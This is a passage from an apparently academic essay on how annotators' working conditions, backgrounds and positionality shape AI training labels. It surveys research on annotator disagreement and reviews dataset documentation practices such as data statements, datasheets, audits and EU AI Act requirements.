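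Workers are also organising across borders. Dachwitz (2026) reported in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that more than a hundred people attended the online launch of Data Workers United in late November 2026. The network says it was inspired by works councils at TikTok and at two outsourcing companies in Germany, an association of data labellers in Kenya and strikes by content moderators in Spain. Confidentiality clauses often prevent workers from discussing their work, which makes organising harder. The demands in Dachwitz's report concern pay, protection and recognition. It isn't clear yet whether such groups will gain any say over guidelines, though workers with some job security can question guidelines more safely.

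Regulators are now looking at how platforms monitor workers. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria against Scale AI, the company behind the annotation platform Outlier. According to noyb's *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers, who must pass biometric identity checks to earn money, and its customers include Meta, OpenAI and Google. *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports noyb's allegation that trackers from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook ran while people worked.

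Scale AI says that it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them (EconoTimes, *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform*, 2026). In early November, *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) noted that regulators had not established any wrongdoing. Even if the practices prove legal, consent means less when someone would lose their income by refusing.

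At the other end of the market, AI companies are hiring experts. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reported that platforms such as Mercor supply doctors, lawyers and engineers to teach and grade models, and that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. That rate is more than 200 times the hourly wage in Buenos Aires in 2019, though an advertised rate doesn't show how much work anyone gets.

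Experts probably have more authority over labels than Gonzalo had, because the client is paying for knowledge it lacks. If a lawyer tells an AI company that an eviction notice is invalid, the company would be foolish to mark the lawyer wrong. But whether a chatbot should help landlords write eviction notices isn't a purely legal question, so the company can make that decision itself.

### When a model applies written principles

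AI companies can also have a model do the labelling. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), researchers at Anthropic gave a model pairs of answers and asked it which was less harmful according to a principle drawn at random from a short list. They used the model's choices as training data, although people still judged which answers were more helpful. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models and said that Claude used the document to create training data, including rankings of possible responses.

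In prescriptive annotation, a company that once needed hundreds of people to apply its guideline can now have a few people write principles and a model apply them to every case. This gives more influence to the people who write the principles, choose the model and decide how to check its work. They don't control every label, since written principles, like guidelines, have gaps. Where a principle is vague, the model relies on patterns from its earlier training, which include the habits of web writers and past annotators.

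Using models instead of human annotators has advantages. Fewer people have to read violent or abusive text for their job, and anyone can criticise principles that a company publishes. Changing a definition also becomes cheaper. If tenants proposed that "urgent" should include damage to health over several months, the software firm could have a model relabel all 50,000 letters and show the manager which ones had become higher priority. With human annotators, the firm could easily justify not trying because of the cost.

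The main loss is that fewer people can notice a bad rule. Röttger and colleagues point out that in prescriptive annotation, disagreement can reveal that a guideline is unclear or incomplete. A model may apply the two-day rule consistently to every letter about mould, and the firm could mistake that consistency for quality. The firm should pay some people, including tenants, to label a sample of the letters without seeing the model's answers. It should also let them say when the rule itself seems wrong, which most of the workers in Venezuela had no way to do.

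## Positionality: what a person's background does to the data

The software firm might pay tenants to label a sample of letters in the hope that they will notice things the office workers miss. Whether they do depends on how much people's backgrounds affect the labels they give. Researchers have found clear differences between the labels of different groups of annotators, but also that knowing someone's group is little help in predicting that person's labels.

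Positionality is the social position and experience from which a person interprets something. In *NLPositionality*, Santy, Liang and colleagues (2023) trace it to demographics, identity and life experiences. Culture largely assigns some of these, such as race and nationality, while political views and life history are more personal.

Demographics are only part of a person's background. Two annotators who are both white women of 40 with a degree would fill in a demographic form identically. But if one grew up in a damp rented flat with a brother who had asthma, and the other in a dry house that her parents owned, a letter about mould may mean different things to them.

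If the first woman thinks landlords should treat mould within a week, that is an opinion. Her childhood may have influenced it, but her brother had the same childhood and may disagree. Living in the flat did not make her an expert on damp, though she may know better than a surveyor how long a family will put up with mould before writing to the landlord.

### What keeping every label involves

Perspectivism is the view that differing labels on subjective tasks can all be valid, so projects that follow it keep every label. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) add that a model should then learn how interpretations vary across a population rather than a single agreed answer.

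Suppose the housing association wants to know whether its automatic replies insult people. Ten annotators read two of the replies. Three annotators are tenants, and the other seven have never rented from the association.

| Automatic reply | Tenants who find it insulting | Others who find it insulting | Total | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Please remember to ventilate your home." | 3 of 3 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 10 | Not insulting |
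| "Your letter is number 212 in our queue." | 1 of 3 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 10 | Not insulting |

A majority vote gives both replies the same label. Some projects record the proportion instead, but it is 0.4 for both. To discover that the first reply insults every tenant, the firm must store each label with an annotator code and ask the annotators whether they are tenants.

A firm should also be careful with such small groups. If four of the ten annotators objected at random, all three tenants would be among them one time in 30. Across 300 replies with four objections each, chance alone would make the tenants seem united in about ten.

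Keeping every label therefore creates extra work. The firm has to publish or store a row for each annotator and text, protect the annotators' identities, and train a model to predict either each annotator's answers or the spread of answers. It also needs a way to find mistakes, because a label someone clicked by accident doesn't reflect their perspective. The association still has to decide whether to send the reply about ventilation, since perspectivism gives it better information but no rule for making that decision.

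### Beliefs and ratings of racism

For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran two studies with American participants. In one, 641 people rated the same 15 posts. Five were anti-Black, five were in African American English, and five merely contained swearwords. In the other, 173 people rated 571 posts from existing datasets, with six people rating each post. Participants said how offensive and how racist they found each post, without being given a definition, and answered questions about their beliefs.

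In the 15-post study, participants' beliefs mattered more than their race or gender. People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs found the anti-Black posts less racist (correlation −0.57), as did more conservative people (−0.44). Black participants rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness on average and white participants rated them 3.59, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how racist they found them. To the researchers' surprise, the two groups also did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the posts in African American English.

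The correlation between annotators' racist beliefs and their labels is partly to be expected, because the two are close to being the same opinion. The scale measures whether people deny racial inequality or resent minorities, and one of the posts asks why there is no white history month. Anyone who shares that sentiment is unlikely to call it racist. The correlation is still a serious problem for a project that hires annotators without asking what they think, but it does little to explain how people's lives led them to those opinions.

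Whether annotators' beliefs made them stricter or more lenient also depended on the text. In the 571-post study, conservative annotators rated posts in African American English as more racist than liberals did, while annotators with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less racist.

Sap and colleagues then looked at Perspective API, a widely used commercial program that scores text for toxicity. On anti-Black posts, its scores correlated more strongly with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs (0.29) than with the ratings of people who scored low (0.17). The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the researchers call this part of their work a pilot.

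### Whose judgments a dataset matches

Santy and colleagues asked which demographic groups agree most with a dataset's existing labels. They took 300 items from Social Chemistry, a dataset about whether actions are socially acceptable, and 300 from Dynahate, a dataset of hate speech. Volunteers relabelled them on a website where people take part in experiments to learn about themselves. By May 2023, 1,096 people from 87 countries had given 16,299 labels. The team averaged each group's ratings of each item and calculated how strongly those averages correlated with the original labels.

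Some items divided people sharply, such as "telling a woman what to do", which men on average rated as okay and women rated as bad. Both datasets' labels matched the ratings of college-educated people from English-speaking countries particularly well. The correlation with Dynahate's labels was 0.70 for people who had lived longest in English-speaking countries and 0.39 for those from Latin America. The labels also matched the ratings of people similar to the original annotators, who for Dynahate were mostly young, white and British.

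Part of the gap between regions comes from the number of ratings. An average over many people contains less noise than one person's rating, so it usually correlates better with other measures. Participants from English-speaking countries supplied about 13 ratings for each Dynahate item, while Latin American participants supplied 65 ratings in total across all 300 items. If each item had only one rating from the English-speaking group, that group's correlation would be about 0.47, according to a rough calculation based on how much its members agreed with one another. The remaining gap is small and could easily be due to chance.

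Noise doesn't explain all the differences between groups, though. Non-native speakers of English supplied more than three ratings per item and had a correlation of 0.46. The correlation for native speakers was 0.70, and it would still be about 0.62 with as few ratings per item as the non-native speakers supplied.

The pattern was also weaker for some models than for the datasets. For Perspective API, white participants had the lowest correlation of any ethnic group, which Santy and colleagues had not expected. They acknowledge that demographics may be a poor measure of positionality, because beliefs vary within every group, and that their volunteers don't represent the world's population.

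### How poorly a form predicts a person's labels

If demographic groups label text differently, a model should predict an annotator's labels better when given the annotator's group. Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, using 111,780 toxicity labels from 5,002 Americans. Their starting model had a shared part that processed the text and a separate final layer for each annotator. They then added a layer for each demographic group, such as one for all women and another for all men. As a control, they built the same model with annotators shuffled between the groups at random.

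Real demographic groups did no better than shuffled ones. For women's labels, the F1 score was 62.23 without groups, 62.25 with real groups and 62.41 with shuffled groups. Results for age, education and sexual orientation were similar, and none of the differences was significant. Demographic information had little room to improve the predictions, since the model had already learned from other labels by the same person.

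An easier test is to predict the labels of people who are not in the training data. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment. Each text came with the annotator's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an ID number, both or neither.

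For familiar annotators, adding demographics improved the predictions, and adding the ID improved them much more. For new annotators, demographics gave almost no improvement over the text alone. The researchers concluded that the model was using demographics to identify individuals, since a description such as "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree" may fit only one person in a dataset. They found the largest gains for people with a unique combination of traits and no consistent gain for people who shared their combination with many others.

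Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, however, reported in 2023 that demographics predicted individual ratings better than annotator IDs did. Orlikowski and colleagues suggest that differences in the datasets or model designs may explain the conflicting results.

In *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, Hu and Collier (2024) used regression on ten sets of labels to estimate how much of the variation came from facts about the annotators, after allowing for differences between texts. These facts explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation. By contrast, the same kind of facts, together with political attitudes and media habits, explained 72% of the variation in how Americans said they voted in 2012.

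Santy and colleagues had collected two of the ten sets. Annotators' demographics explained 0.5% of the variation in the social acceptability set and 1.7% in the hate speech set, though many volunteers had left parts of the form blank.

Annotators' attitudes may predict their labels better than their demographics do. Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, had 43 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom label 1,600 texts from two datasets of online gender-based violence, which includes sexist and misogynistic posts. Men were more likely than women to label a text as sexist, but the difference was not significant after the team corrected for running multiple tests. Hostility to feminism remained significant. Annotators who scored high on it had about a fifth of the odds of labelling a text as sexist compared with those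 who scored moderately.

People with high scores for authoritarianism were more likely to call a text sexist, which the researchers link to a belief that women need protecting. But people with very high scores showed no significant effect, and with so few annotators, a few unusual people could produce either result. Agreement was also close to chance, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a measure similar to kappa that allows for missing labels) of 0.02. Such low agreement could reflect real differences of view or careless clicking.

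### How groups can differ when individuals are hard to predict

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about an individual from a group average. A small calculation shows why the two sets of findings are compatible.

Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another would label a certain post as hateful, and the groups are the same size. The difference is large, and any survey of a few hundred people would detect it. But guessing a person's label from their group would be right only 60% of the time, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Across both groups, half of all the labels are "hateful", so the variance of a label is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each group's average lies 0.1 from the overall average, so the share of the variance that group membership explains is:

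0.1² / 0.25 = 0.04

A gap of 20 percentage points therefore explains only 4% of the variation, which is in the range that Hu and Collier found. A gap of that size could still matter a great deal to a dataset, although their figures are often quoted as evidence that background hardly matters. If three people label the post and the majority decides, the label will be "hateful" about 65% of the time when all three come from the first group and about 35% of the time when all three come from the second. With 101 people from one group, the figures are about 98% and 2%, so adding annotators from the same group makes the label more reliable but also more one-sided.

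Averaging also explains some of the contrast. Sap and colleagues calculated their correlation of −0.57 from each person's average over five posts, which smooths out inconsistencies in that person's ratings. Beliefs accounted for about a third of the variation between those averages. Hu and Collier estimated that, in Sap and colleagues' larger set of posts, demographics and attitudes together explained 4.5% of the variation in individual labels. That estimate is probably too low, because the regression gives each trait one effect for all texts. If conservative annotators are stricter about some posts and more lenient about others, the two tendencies partly cancel out.

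For the software firm, all this is a good reason to recruit tenants, but not to treat any one of them as the tenants' spokesperson. It is also a reason not to have a language model pretend to be a tenant as a shortcut. Hu and Collier tried this kind of role-play with models from 2023. On a set of labels about irony, annotators' traits explained about 9% of the variation, but describing those traits to the models improved predictions by only about 1%. Newer models may play the part better, but a description like "woman, 40, tenant" still leaves out personal details such as whether the woman's brother had asthma.

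### Asking annotators how they reached a judgment

Two teams have recently tried to capture positionality as something people do while they read, instead of recording it on a form beforehand. Arzberger, Offerman and colleagues (2026), in *Label from Somewhere*, call their version "reflexive annotating", after reflexivity, the practice of examining how one's position affects one's work. They recruited 30 crowdworkers and later interviewed five of them.

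Participants stated their ethnicity, gender and ability, and noted how these had affected their lives. They then rated the fairness of two adverts, one for a secretarial job and one for luxury skincare. Finally, they highlighted passages, tagged them with the parts of their identity that seemed relevant, and explained the connection.

People mentioned different parts of their identity depending on the text. One Black woman tagged gender when she criticised the job advert's reference to a male-dominated executive team, and ethnicity when she objected to the skincare advert's treatment of darker skin. A demographic form would have recorded her gender and ethnicity without showing which one mattered to which judgment. Another participant first rated the job advert "very fair", then realised that its requirement for native English speakers would exclude fluent bilingual people.

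The tags didn't always fit the explanations. The same participant wrote about people who couldn't afford luxury products but tagged the passage "gender". The researchers also asked all participants how identity had shaped their view, so it makes sense that they mentioned it. Because the study had no comparison group, it can't show how often people would have had these thoughts without being asked.

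### The AXLE experiment

Munir and colleagues did include a comparison group. Their procedure, AXLE (short for "Axis-guided eXperience ELicitation"), comes before any labelling and has three steps:

1. The annotator reads a short story about a public dispute, such as a town meeting over housing for migrants.
2. A chatbot asks up to five questions about how the annotator's own life relates to it. Its instructions list seven areas, including class, language and disability, which it must not name.
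3. A language model turns the answers into a first-person account of at least 120 words, which the annotator can reread while labelling.

The experiment had 104 annotators, of whom 60 went through AXLE and 44 went straight to labelling. About half of each group had relevant experience, such as having migrated. Everyone labelled ten posts about immigration, religion or gender, which produced 1,040 annotations of 30 posts. The researchers created the posts to be ambiguous. One reads, "There's nothing wrong with wanting your hometown to stay recognizable."

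| Measure | With AXLE | Without AXLE |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Average relevance to the annotator's identity, from 1 to 5 | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Average entropy of the labels on a post | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.066 | 0.111 |

Entropy measures how widely the labels spread. With five possible labels, it is 0 if everyone chooses the same one and 2.32 bits if the labels divide evenly. So annotators who had been through AXLE saw more harm on average and also disagreed more. Agreement, measured by alpha, fell for the posts on religion and gender but rose slightly, from 0.082 to 0.096, for those on immigration, which had more than half of the participants.

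Choosing annotators for their experience had less effect than talking to them about it. Annotators with relevant experience found the posts more personally relevant, but their harm ratings didn't differ significantly from other people's. Munir and colleagues conclude that positionality behaves like a state that a task can activate rather than a fixed attribute. In a sample of the annotators' written reasons, people who had been through AXLE appealed to their own experience, group membership or familiarity with a kind of talk in 51% of their reasons, compared with 21% in the other group.

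The higher harm ratings could also be due to a demand characteristic, psychologists' term for a cue that suggests to participants what the researchers want. Someone who has just told a chatbot about their experience of prejudice may guess that they are supposed to find prejudice in the posts. Munir and colleagues accept this possibility, but offer the rise in entropy as their main evidence against it. They argue that if participants were all trying to please the researchers, their labels should have converged.

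That argument is weaker than it seems because people differ in how much they try to please. If half of the annotators raised their ratings to suit the researchers and the others didn't, the labels would spread out too. The team closely read the reasons given by 12 AXLE participants, and two of them ended all ten of their reasons with the same sentence, which looks more like compliance than reflection.

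The posts about gender are better evidence. Their average harm rating hardly changed (2.94 without AXLE and 2.88 with it), while entropy, a measure of how spread out the ratings were, rose from 1.74 to 2.11. A wish to seem sensitive to harm would not obviously push some people's ratings down. For posts about religion, however, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 with little change in the spread, which is what eagerness to please would produce. Each comparison rests on six to ten posts. A stronger test would give the comparison group an equally long chat on an unrelated subject, or tell some participants that the researchers expected most of the posts to be harmless.

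Even if AXLE works as its makers believe, it suits only descriptive annotation, such as the survey about insulting replies. A procedure that spreads the labels out would make it harder to apply a consistent rule for urgency. The model can also misrepresent participants. Five of the 12 accounts that the researchers checked against the conversations contained something the participant's answers didn't support.

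### What reflection costs the annotators

Both procedures have people revisit parts of their lives that labelling work doesn't usually involve. One man told Arzberger and colleagues that it was emotional to remember his childhood experience of assimilation, and a white woman felt guilty about her advantages. Another woman was uncomfortable until she was reassured that the recruitment platform wouldn't share her answers. Some participants wrote as little as possible, and one wrote only "Women". The researchers interpret this as a choice to withhold effort or feeling, though people in a hurry would also write very little.

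In the AXLE study, several participants disclosed discrimination, insecure immigration status or hostility to their religion. Munir and colleagues had limited conversations with the chatbot to five turns and told it not to press people on sensitive subjects. They describe the emotional burden on workers as a deliberate part of the design and want anyone who uses the design on a large scale to take that burden into account. They also warn that somebody could use a similar procedure to push labels in a direction chosen in advance.

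Paying for the extra time, about eight minutes in the AXLE study, makes up for only part of this burden. A crowdworker who depends on a platform's approval may not feel free to skip a question about racism. The tenants hired by the software firm would have even more reason to be cautious, because the firm's client is their landlord. The firm could make the personal questions optional, keep the answers from the association and delete them after the labelling. It would then lose some of the detail that makes reflexive annotation attractive, but a tenant shouldn't have to tell her landlord's contractor about her son's asthma to get paid.

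### When researchers describe themselves

Researchers make more decisions about a dataset than annotators do, and some now publish a positionality statement, a short account of who they are. Havens and colleagues include one near the start of their 2020 paper. They place their work in the United Kingdom in the 21st century and identify themselves as three women and one man, of American, German and Scottish nationality, who are mainly academic researchers. They list their experience in NLP, human-computer interaction, data visualisation and digital work on culture and heritage.

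One argument for positionality statements is that they help readers understand a team's decisions. Santy and colleagues recommend them alongside a record of every design choice, so that others can follow the reasons behind a dataset. Havens and colleagues also see a statement as part of their broader idea of reproducibility. Writing one early may also prompt a team to notice who is missing while it can still invite them.

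A positionality statement is more helpful when its authors connect their position to their work. Santy and colleagues say that their team prefers quantitative methods and therefore assumes that researchers can fix and measure positionality, which helps explain why they express it as a correlation. They add that they know the harms they study mainly from research and not from personal experience. Arzberger and colleagues write that none of them relies on crowdwork for income, and that they can buy workers' time on platforms where others earn their living. This is directly relevant to their study, which asked crowdworkers for painful memories.

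The Havens statement is less detailed. It has at least one visible effect, which is that Havens and colleagues cite British statistics on computing students because they situated the work in Britain. But they don't say what being German or female changed. Arzberger and colleagues cite Soedirgo and Glass's complaint that researchers too often reduce positionality to a checklist of identities or a fixed declaration.

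The research on annotators supports that complaint. If age, gender, race and education predict so little about how a person will label a tweet, a researcher's gender and nationality probably explain little about why she chose a label scheme. Such facts could still be informative in bulk. A thousand positionality statements might show that hardly anyone who builds hate speech datasets has been a frequent target of hate speech, and the calculation about groups suggests that this could skew a field even if it didn't explain any single decision. A survey could collect the same information without attaching names.

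Disclosing personal background in a positionality statement is riskier for some authors than for others. A white man with a permanent job can describe himself without risk. A gay researcher from a country that punishes homosexuality, or one who hasn't told an employer about an illness, could lose a great deal. Leaving this information out only partly solves the problem once statements become normal, because readers may wonder why it is missing. A joint description doesn't easily protect team members' privacy either. If four named authors say that they are three women and one man of three nationalities, colleagues can work out who is who.

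Reviewers often assess papers without knowing who wrote them, so Santy and colleagues suggest adding a positionality statement after a paper has been accepted. This protects authors from prejudice, but the reviewers, who could have asked for changes, never see the statement.

None of these three teams shows that writing a statement changed its study. Researchers could test whether statements have any effect by asking half of a group of dataset projects to write one before drafting their guidelines, then having outsiders compare the guidelines without knowing which teams wrote statements. Writing a statement might make teams more careful, or it might let them feel that describing the problem was enough to deal with it.

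Until someone runs that test, the safest statements are probably those that name a decision and the relevant experience its makers had or lacked. The housing association could state that nobody who wrote the first guideline had lived with mould, and that the guideline covered only dangers within two days. This would show the next landlord which rule to check without exposing anyone's private life.

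## Documents that record a dataset's origins and gaps

The housing association may admit that nobody who wrote its guideline had lived with mould, but this helps the next landlord only if the association includes that admission with the dataset. Researchers have proposed several standard documents for passing on such facts, including the data statement, the datasheet and the data biography.

### What each document covers

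*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) borrows its idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers report standard facts about the people they study. The original version of a data statement explains why a dataset's makers chose its texts, which language variety they are in, and when, where and for whom people produced them. It also describes the writers or speakers and the annotators by age, gender, ethnicity, native language and class, and states which of these details the makers don't know.

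Bender and Friedman illustrate the purpose of data statements with an invented case. An American hospital develops a program that looks for signs of disease outbreaks in local tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The program works badly there because its component for identifying English was trained only on edited American and British text, and discards most of the relevant Nigerian tweets as "not English". The staff in Abuja could have spotted this problem before relying on the program if the component had come with a data statement.

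In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) follow the example of electronics, where every component comes with a sheet on how it behaves and what it is for. They ask the makers of any dataset, not only language datasets, on whose behalf they worked, who funded them and how much any crowdworkers earned. For data about people, they also ask whether those people knew about the collection, agreed to it and can withdraw. Makers are supposed to read the questions before they collect anything, while they can still change their plans.

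The statistician Heather Krause's data biography covers only who owns a dataset and who collected it, where, when, why and how. The bias-aware methodology uses it when stakeholders cannot be reached.

### One dataset, three documents

Bender and Friedman wrote a data statement for about 19,000 tweets that Zeerak Waseem, later the lead author of *Disembodied Machine Learning*, had collected with Dirk Hovy to study hate speech. Waseem and Hovy found the tweets by searching for a list of terms, some suggested by members of feminist Facebook groups. According to the statement, about 23% of the tweets were reactions to *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show, and most of the racist tweets concerned Islam.

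The labels came from 1,065 crowdworkers and 16 experts chosen for their understanding of feminism. For the crowdworkers, the statement gives only their countries of residence. Eleven of the experts were white Europeans, and 12 had Danish as their only native language. Nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets for information about themselves.

A developer who reads this can see that the tweets are a poor basis for a general hate speech detector. A program trained on them would learn about sexism partly from insults to contestants on a cooking show, and might miss racism that has nothing to do with Islam. But the statement doesn't mention who funded the work or what the crowdworkers earned. The other two documents would have prompted different answers:

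| Fact about the tweets | Data statement (2018) | Datasheet | Data biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which kinds of English they contain | Yes | No specific question | No |
| Who labelled them | Background and training | Role and pay | No |
| Who funded the work | No | Yes | Only if it explains why the data exist |
| Whether the writers agreed | No | Yes | Only as part of how |
| Who owns the data | No | Partly, through licences | Yes |

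Dataset makers could complete all three documents without showing who decided what counted as sexist, or whether a crowdworker who disagreed could challenge that decision.

The data statement has since expanded to cover many of the datasheet's topics. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) present a third version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*. It has 17 parts and draws on work with Deaf and Indigenous communities. In this version, dataset makers report their funding, any conflicts of interest, how they obtained consent and how they decided what to pay. The guide also recommends a process for handling requests to remove data, and an interview in which an outsider asks the team a question for each part of the form.

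The guide also recommends publishing the statement even when the data must stay private, which would suit the tenants' letters. Describing the three office workers who annotated the letters would be harder, because a list of their ages and ethnicities would identify them. The guide advises giving ranges for small groups, but ranges might not protect them either.

### Markl's questions about gaps

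Describing what a dataset contains can make it easy to overlook what is absent. Markl therefore designed an exercise that starts with the gaps in the data and its documentation. Markl asks teams to consider whether to build the dataset at all before they answer any of the exercise's questions, a step added after an anonymous reviewer pointed out that it was missing.

Markl tried the questions on two speech collections. One was the 2021 release of Common Voice English, with 2,015 hours of checked recordings from more than 75,000 volunteers. The other was Switchboard-2, a set of late-1990s phone conversations between strangers.

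| Question | Common Voice English | Switchboard-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who and what is missing? | Many African and Asian kinds of English, and most people under 19 or over 50. Many speakers gave no gender or accent | Older people and nearly all second-language speakers. The makers did not record race |
| Who is harmed? | Nobody clearly during collection. Later, people whom the resulting software misunderstands | Nobody clearly during collection. Later, people whose speech the test leaves out |
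| Why are there gaps? | Volunteers need technology and skills, and some may not want their voices in such a collection | The makers recruited through universities and their own contacts |
| Who does the work? | Anonymous volunteers, who can earn a place on a leader board | Paid speakers, though the documents don't give the sum, and research staff |
| How could it be different? | Local campaigns designed with the speakers, and more encouragement to give details | Wider advertising, for instance through schools, and a record of ethnicity |

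Mozilla could fill gaps in its dataset's documents by requiring every volunteer to state an accent, gender and age. Developers could then test whether their software works equally well for everyone. But Mozilla would also be taking more private information from unpaid volunteers, and some would leave or lie. Markl would rather Mozilla encourage volunteers to give these details and explain how it will use the answers.

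The questions about purpose and money reveal the most about power. The makers of Switchboard-2 wanted to develop speaker recognition, which identifies people by their voices, and the US Department of Defense paid for the collection. Researchers now use parts of it to test speech transcription software. A list of the speakers' ages and home states would not reveal the original purpose or the funder. Readers who know that the department paid still don't know what it asked for or whether it could have vetoed anything.

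Markl worked mainly from published documents, so some of the explanations for gaps are informed guesses. For example, Markl writes that Mozilla "probably" chose short read sentences because conversations are expensive to transcribe. As with the Taiwanese recordings, the people involved might give a different explanation if asked.

### Recording decisions as well as contents

A document that records power has to name decisions and the people who made them. For the tenants' letters, it might include these entries:

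- The association's managers ordered and paid for the dataset because they wanted to find emergencies sooner.
- The repairs manager defined "urgent". The office workers who labelled the letters could ask about the definition but couldn't change it.
- The software firm could have turned down the contract. Tenants could not keep their letters out, because nobody told them about the project.
- The firm keeps the labelled letters and earns money from selling the sorter. Tenants have no say over either.

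Datasheets already cover the first entry and part of the third. But a simple answer about consent can mislead, because people may have agreed to something else. *Right the docs* (Reid and Williams, 2023), a preprint on how speech datasets are documented, gives the example of LibriSpeech. Its makers used recordings from volunteers who had agreed to read audiobooks, but not to appear in a dataset. Researchers built another dataset, VoxCeleb, with speech from YouTube videos without the speakers' consent.

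The forms are less useful for finding out whether annotators could refuse. The third version of the data statement covers how dataset makers set the rate of pay, but a fair rate doesn't show whether annotators could reject a category without being banned, a question relevant to the Venezuelan workers who labelled hate speech.

Milagros Miceli and a larger team addressed this problem in *Documenting Data Production Processes* (2022), working for two and a half years with data workers at companies in Bulgaria and Argentina. They proposed documenting how people produce data, not just the finished dataset, and designing the documents around workers' needs. This makes the documents useful before the dataset is finished. For example, a running record of the client's decisions and the reasons for them could have helped the annotators in Buenos Aires who had to guess whether an SUV was a car.

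When a company prepares a dataset for a client, it needs the client's cooperation to document the data's origins and gaps, since the client knows what the data are for and may want to keep that purpose secret. Documentation also takes paid time, which a company that wins contracts by being cheap won't easily find unless its clients ask for it.

### What dataset makers write down

The largest audit covered Hugging Face, a website where developers share models and datasets. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty description, but these accounted for 95% of downloads. The download figure is more relevant to a developer choosing a popular dataset. It doesn't show that descriptions attract users, because makers may put more effort into describing datasets that people already use.

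Even the descriptions of popular datasets contained little about social effects. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with descriptions, 86% filled in every main section of the site's template, but the section on social impact, bias and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found a similar pattern in 321 descriptions from the site. The descriptions included about two-thirds of the expected information on a dataset's structure, but only 17% of the expected information on how people had created it.

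Information about power is even scarcer. For *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025, first released in 2023), Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets on four websites. Ninety-five pages described tasks people had used the dataset for, but only six named a funder. Of the 38 datasets about people, two had information on consent. None of the 100 pages included an analysis of how the dataset might affect the people in it. Some of this information may have been in papers the team did not check, and many of the datasets were old.

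Nearly every dataset page on Hugging Face and the UC Irvine repository linked to papers or systems that used the dataset, while no page on the other two sites did. Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences to whether a site's form has a place for the information. If they are right, a website could get more dataset makers to name their funders by adding a field to its form, though this wouldn't ensure that the answers were informative.

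*CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the machine learning conference NeurIPS required every dataset submission in 2026 to include a machine-readable file, in the Croissant format, with details relevant to responsible use. Across 602 dataset papers, Arda and colleagues found information for an average of 19.2 of the format's 30 fields. More than 90% of the papers discussed limitations, but fewer than a quarter reported when the data was collected.

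This looks better than what the earlier audits found, but the studies aren't comparable. Arda and colleagues examined papers, where authors have more room and face reviewers, while the earlier teams examined web pages. In addition, a language model extracted the information from 500 of the papers, and no person checked it.

Thorough documentation can still miss problems in part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes the data statement for XtremeSpeech, a collection of extreme speech from four countries, as exemplary. But annotator agreement in the Kenyan part had a kappa of only 0.13, close to what chance would produce. The statement gives one answer to each question for the whole collection, so a developer who wants only the Kenyan data can't tell from it how reliable those labels are. Dataset makers could fix this by reporting agreement separately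 for each language.

### Whether developers use the documents

Reid and Williams interviewed 13 people who work with speech data and compared the documents for nine datasets. Some interviewees build datasets to order or buy them from companies. Others, whom the researchers call "scavengers", look for free datasets because they can't afford commercial ones. Scavengers depend most on documents because they have no supplier to ask.

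Eight of the nine datasets had information on the speakers' gender, but only two had information on their accents. None had a statement of its biases or limitations, according to the table in the preprint of *Right the docs*. One interviewee had worked with a well-known dataset for some time before noticing, from listening to it, that all the voices were North American. The dataset's makers had said so in their paper, but the information wasn't where the interviewee needed it, and nobody can check 100,000 hours of recordings by ear.

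The interviews show that developers want better documents, but not whether those documents would change their decisions. The best test of that is a 2021 experiment by Karen Boyd, which Reid and Williams cite in support of datasheets. Boyd gave 23 machine learning engineers a dataset with deliberate ethical problems and had them think aloud while they used it. The 11 engineers who received a datasheet raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the others.

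That is encouraging, but the experiment was small, and participants risked nothing by talking about a problem in front of a researcher. An engineer at the software firm who notices that the letters exclude tenants who phone still has to persuade a manager to delay the product. A stronger test would give real teams datasets with and without datasheets, then compare which datasets they chose, what they changed and how well their systems worked for the people flagged in the datasheets.

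### What the law requires

The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents for regulators. *SIEVE* (2025) contrasts this requirement with how little dataset makers document. Under the Act as adopted, the requirement applied to new models from August 2025, the European Commission could begin to enforce it in August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's template for the summary covers the main datasets, the websites that supplied the most text, and any use of licensed, customer or machine-written data.

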